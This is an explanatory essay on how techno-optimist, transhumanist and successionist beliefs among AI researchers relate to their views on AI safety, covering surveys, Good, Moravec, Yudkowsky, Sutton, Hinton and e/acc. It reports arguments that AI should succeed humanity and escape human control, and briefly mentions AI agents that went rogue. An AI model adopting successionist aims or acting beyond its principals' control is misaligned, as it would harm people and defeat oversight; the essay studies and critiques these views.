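# Techno-optimism and transhumanism among AI researchers, and their bearing on attitudes to AI safety

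## What techno-optimism and transhumanism mean, and how researchers' beliefs are measured

Techno-optimism is the belief that technological progress is, on balance and in the long run, a strong force for good. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Both ideas have prominent supporters among the people who build artificial intelligence (AI). Critics of both ideas suspect that they distort how those people think about AI safety, meaning the work and rules intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control.

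Techno-optimist or transhumanist beliefs could make a researcher either less or more cautious about AI. A researcher who expects technology to cure ageing may resent anything that delays the cure. Another with the same hope may think there is more to lose if AI goes wrong, and so want to go carefully. Only evidence about actual researchers can show which response is more common, and that evidence is easy to misread, partly because people use the terms "techno-optimism" and "transhumanism" loosely.

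### Two ideas that come apart

In its everyday form, techno-optimism is the view that technology has so far done more good than harm overall, even though some technologies have been harmful. *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, describes technological optimists as people who think that humans are much better off than ever before, largely because of innovation, and who expect new inventions to solve many of today's problems.

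In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that the good prevails over the bad and that technology does much to bring this about. By a stance he means a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person stays committed to over time. Versions of techno-optimism differ in how far the good prevails, how certain this is, and how much technology contributes. In the strongest version, the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weakest version claims only that the good could prevail by a small margin, with technology as an important but not decisive help. Danaher thinks the strong form is indefensible and partially defends a modest one, in which the outcome depends on what people do.

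Peter Königs, in a reply to Danaher, contrasts this with a simpler account, on which techno-optimists just believe that technology makes the world better. Danaher had rejected the simpler account because a bad world can get slightly better and still be bad, as it would if everyone got one extra ice cream a week and nothing else changed. A researcher may think that technology has greatly improved life and will continue to do so, but that war and poverty still leave the world in a bad state. That researcher is a techno-optimist on the simpler account but not on Danaher's. The simpler account is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term and easier to measure with a questionnaire.

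Transhumanists have a more specific aim. According to a 1990 definition quoted in Max More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, they seek to use science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". Nick Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* calls human nature "a work-in-progress" and lists the changes under discussion, including much longer healthy lives, the end of disease, and greater intellectual and emotional capacities. The essay also mentions the possibility of creating superintelligent machines, so AI was an original part of the transhumanist programme.

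The psychologist Steven Pinker is an optimist who rejects enhancement. Danaher treats Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* as perhaps the paradigm case of optimism about the present, since it argues that life has improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years on measures from child mortality to democratic government. Yet in an interview excerpted in the blog post *Steven Pinker on Transhumanism, Means-End Rationality and Cultural Appropriation*, Pinker doubts that genetic engineering, nanotechnology or neural implants will enhance human nature. He says that psychological traits depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, many of them with harmful side effects, and that putting foreign objects into a healthy brain is "a really bad idea". His objections are practical, and he does not argue that a longer or cleverer life would be undesirable. His example shows that someone can be optimistic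 about progress without supporting enhancement, but he is not an AI researcher, so it does not show how common that combination is in the field.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, is a transhumanist who fears AI. In 2007 he defended transhumanism as common sense without exceptions, arguing that if it is good to save a child and to cure a sick 45-year-old, it is good to save a life at any later age. In 2025 Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published a book about AI that surpasses humans. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will lose control of such AI by default. Their worry is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Yudkowsky's transhumanism is consistent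 with this fear, because anyone who wants people to live for thousands of years has a strong reason to fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

Some scholars think transhumanism is harder to separate from optimism than this. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, notes that More's definition of transhumanism includes the study of "potential dangers", but thinks this underplays transhumanists' faith in a net positive result. For Thomas, a finding that the dangers outweighed the benefits would seem to contravene the ideology. Danaher, in an article answering the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, likewise argues that transhumanism needs optimism to be a compelling worldview. Both could be right about enhancement without contradicting Yudkowsky's position, since a person can be hopeful about medicine,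 and about technology as a whole, while fearing one particular machine. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Transhumanism and AI Toward Prosperity or Extinction*, describes transhumanist attitudes to AI ranging from hostility toward safety work to calls for a slowdown or halt. It places Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, at the cautious end. The grouping is the post's own, and the post does not indicate how many transhumanists hold each view.

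### Four claims

Arguments about AI researchers and their beliefs often run together four claims:

1. AI will bring large benefits.
2. Artificial general intelligence is coming.
3. Human nature should be changed.
4. AI development should be fast.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though surveys define it differently or leave it undefined. Definitions also vary among people who run AI laboratories. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at *all* tasks, a stricter standard that AI would presumably meet later. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

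The second claim is a prediction and the third a value judgement. The fourth is advice, which depends on a view about what is worth risking as well as on predictions. People accept these claims in many combinations. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, grants that large language models are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding. But French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his view that no path to human-level intelligence runs through them. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he called the claim that AI could pose an existential risk "preposterous". LeCun thus combines low concern about extinction with doubt about what current methods can achieve, rather than with a belief that superintelligence is imminent.

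Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, combines the claims differently in an essay announcing a new team to build superintelligence. He expects superintelligence, credits human intelligence and technology with more than doubling life expectancy in 250 years, and wants "much, much more" technology. He also writes that nobody has a reassuring answer to how such a system can be kept safe, and he proposes limiting its autonomy and putting the avoidance of harm before acceleration. The essay does not discuss enhancing human bodies or minds. Its position on speed is hard to classify because Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI while announcing the new team. As a company announcement, the essay is better evidence of what Microsoft AI wants to stand for than of what its staff believe.

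Someone can also be optimistic about the past without accepting the fourth claim. The essay *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* accepts that techno-optimism was fundamentally correct for almost all of human history, but argues that technology's growing power has made the plain version outdated.

A few other labels combine several of the claims. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022, whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. This goes well beyond the third claim, since most transhumanists want people to be the ones who benefit. Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority, which does not by itself imply that AI should be developed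 faster or slower. TESCREAL is Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's label for seven movements they regard as related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

### Ideology, party politics and forecasts

"Ideology" here is a neutral term for a connected set of values and beliefs that guides judgement. Cautious researchers can have an ideology as easily as optimistic ones.

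Techno-optimism and transhumanism are different from party politics. Two researchers who vote for opposing parties may both want medicine to defeat ageing. These beliefs are also different from forecasts, as Danaher's analysis helps to show. Danaher breaks the argument for techno-optimism into premises about the facts, the values by which to judge them, whether the good prevails by those values, and technology's part in that result. Two researchers who both expect AGI by 2035 share a premise about the facts. If only one of them would accept a small chance of extinction in exchange for an early end to disease, they differ in values, but a survey that asked only for dates would record them as agreeing.

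Hopes and forecasts can be hard to separate in practice, because hopes may influence forecasts. One can test whether a researcher's views on different topics are related, for example whether their view of life extension helps to predict their view of AI regulation. One statistical method for this is latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. The analyst decides how many groups to keep and what to call them, so a group labelled "techno-optimists" is partly the analyst's construction.

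### Who counts as an AI researcher

An AI researcher is anyone who publishes or carries out research on AI, from a doctoral student in computer vision to the chief scientist of a leading company. Studies usually reach only part of this population. Published researchers are the easiest to find, but many of them work on narrow technical problems and may seldom think about AGI. Staff of the leading companies may have seen systems that outsiders have not, but their income and careers may also depend on the technology. Founders and famous scientists write widely quoted essays, but they are few and were not selected to represent other researchers. Safety specialists know the arguments about risk best, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried, so polls of this group will show a high level of concern.

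For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors. The sample is too small and selective to give percentages for the whole field. But if the same split holds more widely, a survey of university authors and a survey of company staff would give different pictures of what AI researchers think, even though each could accurately describe the group it covered.

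### Reading a survey

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. A survey with a low rate can still be accurate, but self-selection will distort it if people's decision to take part is related to their opinions. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 colleagues to a survey, and 300 of them want AI development to slow down. If 20 per cent of those 300 reply, but only 10 per cent of the other 700, the survey collects 60 answers from the first group and 70 from the second. About 46 per cent of respondents would then favour a slowdown, compared with 30 per cent of everyone invited. Inviting 10,000 people would not help if the two groups still replied at 20 and 10 per cent.

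Question wording can also shift results, sometimes in ways that hide the belief being studied. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, describes an earlier poll by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. That poll asked by what year human-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of existing, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2050. Because respondents were asked to set catastrophe aside, someone who thought it very unlikely and someone who thought it nearly certain could both have answered 2050.

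Results may not be comparable even when surveys use identical wording. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys differed in population, date and setting, and AI had advanced between them, so the gap cannot show how much being a Harvard student affects agreement.

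Two attitudes can be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, without one causing the other. If researchers who favour radical life extension worry less about AI, the belief might reduce the worry. But a hopeful temperament might produce both the belief and the lack of worry, or people who like working on AI might pick up transhumanist ideas from their colleagues. Statisticians can adjust for age, employer and other factors that a survey recorded, but not for those it left out. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read different texts gives firmer evidence of cause, but only about the effect of the reading, because it cannot assign anyone a lifelong worldview.

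### Risk, safety measures and slowing down

"Attitude to AI safety" can refer to three outcomes, which studies need to measure separately. Perceived risk is how likely or serious a person thinks harm from AI is. Support for a safety measure is approval of a specific step, such as testing or regulation. Willingness to slow down is readiness to accept having AI later, or having less of it, for the sake of safety.

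Questions about perceived risk have the longest history. Müller and Bostrom quote a 1973 report by the AI pioneer Donald Michie on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Their answers don't show what they wanted anyone to do about it.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows how much the outcomes can differ. About 240 to 260 AI researchers rated each statement in a series about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that could feel or experience something. Positive average ratings indicate agreement, and negative ones indicate disagreement.

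| Outcome | Statement, in brief | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 0.29 |
| Safety measure | Developers should put safeguards in place now | 0.79 |
| Safety measure | Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 |
| Slowing or stopping | Governments should discourage development and deployment | −0.53 |
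| Slowing or stopping | Developers should never build it | −0.70 |
| Slowing or stopping | Governments should ban it | −0.91 |

The subject is an unusual kind of AI, and the numbers would not carry over to AI in general. On average, researchers saw some added danger and wanted safeguards from developers, were evenly balanced on regulation, and opposed a ban. A study that reported only one of these items could therefore make the same researchers look either keen on safety or hostile to it. The average for governments *encouraging* development was also negative, at −0.22, so opposing a ban did not mean wanting faster development. Answers varied widely around all these averages, and researchers' values, or something else, might explain that disagreement.

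## Transhumanist and optimistic ideas in the writings of AI researchers

Surveys can record researchers' views but seldom their reasons. Some researchers have explained their reasons at length in books, essays and talks since the 1950s. Most of these writers are famous scientists or company founders, and a surprising number have held both great hopes and great fears about the same machines.

### Machines as rescuers and heirs

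In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, follows this with the work of Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM lecture, Good reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion". He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

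Good sounded more urgent six years later, when he began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he judged that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century.

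His reasoning is incomplete, because machines that design better machines will produce an explosion only if later improvements do not become too hard to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, progress could level off.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. Later writers usually leave out this condition, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In 1998, aged 82, Good quoted his old sentence about survival in a biographical note for an engineering award. He suspected that the word "survival" should now be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat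 obtained a copy from Good's former assistant.

By the 1990s some researchers were describing such machines as humanity's offspring. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that medicine had raised the average life span but not the maximum, which he put near 115 years. He expected people to replace failing organs, then parts of the brain, and finally the whole brain, using nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom. Because people who did this would be turning themselves into machines, Minsky saw little point in asking whether machines would replace "us". He wrote that robots would inherit the earth, but that "they will be our children".

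Minsky discussed safety only briefly. He advised care with anything that can reproduce itself and asked who should decide what the new minds would know and how many there should be. He thought no popular ethical system was ready for such questions, and he proposed no rules.

Minsky also tried his ideas out on several audiences. At least three-quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. He gave no sample sizes, and his friends were not a random sample of scientists, but the anecdote is an early sign that scientists and other people might differ over life extension.

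In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when machines would succeed humans. He compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer vision programs and calculated that matching a whole brain would take about ten thousand supercomputers of the day. Computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected personal computers to have that much power in under fifty years. Humanity would then, he wrote, have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

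Despite his enthusiasm, Moravec wanted strict rules. Robot-run companies would do the work, and their taxes would support a retired human race. The robots would have no vote. Engineers would build something like all of corporate law into the robots' software, competition rules would break up companies that grew too large, and law-abiding companies would jointly suppress rogue ones. He also wanted to restrict human enhancement. People could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up the vote, their income and police protection, and leave Earth.

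These protections would not last for ever. Moravec expected former companies and former humans beyond the reach of taxes and voters to redesign themselves freely, and the faster ones to consume the slower, perhaps including people who stayed on Earth too long. When the interviewer Charles Platt described this outcome as our demise in *Wired* in 1995, Moravec replied, in an extract kept in Elon University's database of predictions, "I don't consider it a demise". He thought the robots would continue humanity, as each generation of children continues the last. Much of his argument depends on this comparison, which is open to challenge because parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly on the understanding that children do not normally hasten their parents' deaths.

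Moravec later left the university for a company making warehouse robots. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, recalls in *Engineering Prophecies* that Moravec told him he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. According to the writer Gwern (2026), Moravec had been publicly silent for almost two decades when a journalist got an interview with him in April 2026. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with the 77-year-old Moravec, reports that he thinks AI is broadly developing as he predicted.

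He admitted that he had been wrong to expect engineers to program advanced AI piece by piece. Today's neural networks learn from data and develop abilities that nobody coded, so he concluded that people will be unable to constrain them. That undermines his 1994 plan, which depended on writing laws into the software. Yet, according to Huxiu, he still regards replacement as a natural change of generations and does not consider it evil. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that his acceptance of being replaced never depended on people staying in control.

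### The Singularity and a change of mind

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for machines that recognise text and speech, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted a "Singularity", a period in which machine intelligence would rapidly surpass human intelligence and change life beyond recognition. He expected AI to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He also predicted that people would merge with machines and eventually escape death by "uploading" their minds, or copying them into computers. Kurzweil discussed the dangers at length and accepted narrow limits on especially hazardous capabilities, but he opposed abandoning whole fields, which he thought would lead to more deaths and cause the work to continue in secret.

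Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was an early reader who drew the opposite lesson after Kurzweil gave him part of the first book. He was alarmed because he took the forecast as seriously as Kurzweil did. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in 2000, Joy recalled feeling sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers and the chance of a bad outcome. He proposed that researchers give up some lines of work altogether.

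The Extropians, a network centred on California, gave transhumanism an organised following. The network grew up around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More co-founded in 1988. Its stated principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation and "dynamic optimism", and its members generally trusted markets and voluntary cooperation more than regulators. Their email list also carried news of AI futurists. In November 2001 a member named Molloy posted *Robots Rising*, which passed on an interview that introduced Moravec as someone who thought robot rule was inevitable and not so bad. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part in the list's discussions.

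Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he argued that people's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves, and that any further problems were "not ours to solve". In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what was right and act on it, which would make safety work largely unnecessary.

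In the following years Yudkowsky gave up that assumption and came to think that a system can be very good at achieving its goals without those goals being good ones. In essays of 2008 he described his earlier view as a grave error. The Institute's purpose changed too. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2025 its president, Nate Soares, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that superintelligence would most likely kill everybody on the planet.

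Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist throughout. He reversed his advice because he changed his mind about the factual question of whether intelligence brings good values with it. A study that recorded only his wish to end ageing would not have shown this change.

### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2006 the Singularity Institute began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, whose fund became an early investor in the company.

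Legg had expressed both hope and worry about AI before DeepMind existed. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by comparing the power of a superintelligent machine to absolute power. He wrote that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring unprecedented prosperity. In 2011 he told an interviewer on the rationalist website LessWrong that AI was his "number one risk for this century". When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

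Elon Musk has said that he helped to start OpenAI partly because of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page about digital life replacing humans. According to Musk, Page called him a "speciesist" for putting human beings ahead of digital life. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes such an argument at a party and summarises Page as believing that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page has not written about this view himself, so the evidence for it comes from people who disagreed with him.

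In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book on the subject and proposed regulation. That May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. Good had expressed a similar fear in 1998, that competition would make restraint impossible. Altman responded by entering the competition, founding OpenAI with Musk and others in December 2015.

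In a 2023 post on Twitter, Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence, helping DeepMind get funded and being "critical in the decision to start openai". This remark and the meeting with Thiel suggest that these writings had some effect on the industry, though Altman may have enjoyed the irony of crediting a critic. The companies also had other reasons to exist. Neural networks were making rapid progress from 2012, and Google would have wanted people who could build them even if there had been no Singularity Summit.

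### Cures and abundance

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, is the fullest account of a company founder's hopes for AI. Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. This might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, and doubling the human life span. He avoided the word "transhumanism" and the religious tone he disliked in other writing about the future, but longer lives and more control over one's own biology are familiar transhumanist aims. He also thought mind uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, though unlikely within the period he discussed.

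Amodei explained in the same essay that he usually concentrates on risks because he sees them as the main obstacle to this good future. Consistent with this, he has supported laws that require AI companies to disclose how they test for severe dangers, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States, and in 2026 called publicly for a slower pace. He also leads a company that builds increasingly powerful models, so one can ask whether his conduct matches his concern. His writing still shows that a person can hope for radical life extension and support regulation.

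Altman has written more openly about changing human beings. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, and that some form of merger between people and machines was therefore "probably our best-case scenario". On this argument, enhancement is a safety measure because it would keep people from falling behind. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and that some people would choose to connect themselves to computers while many others would live much as before. He has also invested in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life.

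Sam Altman's position on regulation has changed more visibly than his hopes for AI. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. By then, competition with China had become a larger part of the debate, and OpenAI had far more to lose from a licensing system that went wrong. In *The Gentle Singularity* he still listed alignment as the first problem to solve, followed by making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

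Altman and Amodei both have commercial reasons to describe AI as momentous. The literary scholar James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology's "prophets" promote a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. This is a good reason to read the essays with care, since warnings can promote a product as much as promises can. Self-interest explains the two men's earlier writing less well. Altman wrote his warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working at Google in 2016 when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper on how learning systems can cause accidents.

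### Succession as a goal

Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, accepts the replacement of humanity by AI more openly than any other researcher of his standing. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. When he announced his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he advised people to "prepare for, but not fear" an inevitable succession from humanity to AI. He quoted Moravec approvingly in the talk.

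Sutton set out the steps of his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. The most intelligent beings will, over time, gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power would pass either to AI or to people enhanced by it. The first of his argument's four steps rules out a lasting worldwide ban, and the next two are forecasts. The fourth, that power goes to the most intelligent, is the most doubtful, because intelligence is only one source of power. Scientists, for example, do not usually govern their countries. Even if all four steps were correct, they would show only that succession will happen, and someone could expect it and still regret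 it.

Sutton approves of AI replacing humans partly because he sees the universe as passing from things that merely replicate, such as animals and plants, to things that are designed, and he thinks humanity should take pride in bringing this about. He told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring or as strangers, and that, as with children, one can try to teach them good values without controlling their whole lives. In talks he has compared calls to pause AI research, limit computing power and control the goals of AI with calls for centralised control of people, and he attributes both to fear. Sutton's optimism, his acceptance of replacement and his opposition to safety rules therefore support one another in a way that Moravec's views of 1994 did not.

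Successionism has few formal institutions, and its supporters disagree about what humanity should pass on. Some ask only that the successors be intelligent, while others want them to be conscious or to preserve something of human culture. Opponents sometimes label people successionists on thin evidence, and the reaction to a recent post by Musk shows how hard it can be to tell who is one. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

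Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk's post to mean that AI should replace the human species. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, and Dean Ball of OpenAI understood it in much the same way. In 2014 Musk had feared what he now presented as a kind of success. However, the post is only one sentence long and does not make clear whether he expects people to survive alongside the machines.

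Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these movements, also accuses Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent in the rationalist movement, of supporting human extinction. Torres quotes an open letter to Steven Pinker in which Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But Alexander's alternative to a permanent ban was to give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment first. He wants superintelligence eventually and caution now. Critics of Yudkowsky also often overlook this combination in his views.

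### Pioneers who disagree about danger

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. They know the technology about equally well and have known one another for decades, yet they disagree sharply about its dangers.

Despite his doubts about language models, LeCun is highly optimistic about AI itself. He expects everyone to have a staff of intelligent digital assistants and has compared the likely effect to a new Renaissance. In this future, people would remain in charge and would not need to change their bodies. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the desire to dominate evolved in social animals, and that machines that did not evolve this way would lack it unless someone built it in. Researchers who fear AI generally answer that a machine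 with almost any goal might seek power to achieve it, even without a desire to dominate.

LeCun wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI but not research and development. He thinks open publication protects against control by a few companies. Jerry Kaplan, another veteran of the field, also thinks the "doomers" are wrong. He defended that view in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue.

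Hinton defended neural networks when few others did. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him for an article published in 1984, and recalls in a book excerpt (2026) that Hinton talked energetically about "massive parallelism", meaning many simple units working at the same time. Good had likewise expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuits. The success of neural networks eventually frightened Hinton. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and in December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

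Hinton still expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and education, but his view of immortality is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's. Engineers can copy a digital network exactly and run it on new hardware, whereas a human brain's knowledge is tied to that particular brain. Hinton therefore said in 2023 that immortality is open to machines but not to us. He also said that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Moravec could have written that sentence, but Hinton meant it as a warning. He wants governments to make companies devote far more of their computing power to safety research. In 2025 he suggested building AI with something like a mother's concern for her child, so that a stronger mind would protect a weaker one.

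Bengio turned to safety at about the same time. In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), he listed among the dangers people's fascination with creating human-like beings, an ambition that Minsky and Moravec had celebrated. His non-profit LawZero, launched in 2025, is working on what he calls "Scientist AI", a system intended to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. He hopes such a system could still speed up scientific discovery while avoiding the main source of danger. He has supported binding regulation and a pause on the most powerful systems, and in 2026 he urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies.

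The three men have similar hopes for medicine and science, so those hopes cannot explain their disagreement. They differ mainly over whether a highly capable machine would come to act against people and how soon such a machine might exist.

### The accelerationist manifestos

Effective accelerationism started with anonymous posts on Twitter and Substack. Its best-known author, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the computer hardware company Extropic. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon and a co-author who called himself Bayeslord presented life and civilisation as consequences of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They argued that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use more energy, and that intelligence helps it do so. They concluded that humanity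 should go along with this process and keep expanding, and that markets rather than a central authority should steer technology.

Verdon and Bayeslord declared no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, and contrasted their movement with transhumanism on that point. This takes the text close to successionism, though many people who put "e/acc" in their online profiles seem to have meant only that they like technology and dislike regulation. A familiar weakness of the thermodynamic argument is that physics can at most describe what tends to happen, not whether people should welcome it, so Verdon and Bayeslord supplied that judgement themselves.

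Marc Andreessen brought the movement to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Andreessen, who is not an AI researcher, co-founded the web browser company Netscape and is now an investor whose firm has funded many AI companies. He presented technology as the main source of growth and of improvement in human life, and intelligent machines as tools that make people more capable. Unlike the founders of e/acc, he kept his focus on human beings. He listed Kurzweil and Verdon, under his pseudonym, among the movement's "patron saints".

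Andreessen argued that AI can save lives, so anyone who delays it causes deaths, which he called "a form of murder". The ideas he listed as enemies included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, the rule of holding back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. His argument about lost lives is persuasive where a delay would postpone a treatment. It doesn't cover a machine that might kill people, because he had already rejected that possibility in an essay a few months earlier. There he called the fear that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", on the grounds that AI is not alive and wants nothing.

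Other technological optimists disagreed with Andreessen's manifesto, which is therefore a poor guide to what techno-optimists in general think about AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that he shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but considered superintelligent AI a special case. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, and being more careful with the rest. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen similarly asked in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) how people can benefit from science while providing enough safety for civilisation to flourish.

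### Readers and believers

It is hard to judge from famous texts how common these ideas are among ordinary researchers. Geraci is one of the few people who went to a laboratory to find out, though he started with the books. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular science writing about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found three shared elements: a sense of alienation in the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and a transformation that gives people purified bodies fit to live there. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the failing human body is the source of alienation, a world of computers is the heavenly new world, and an uploaded mind replaces the purified body.

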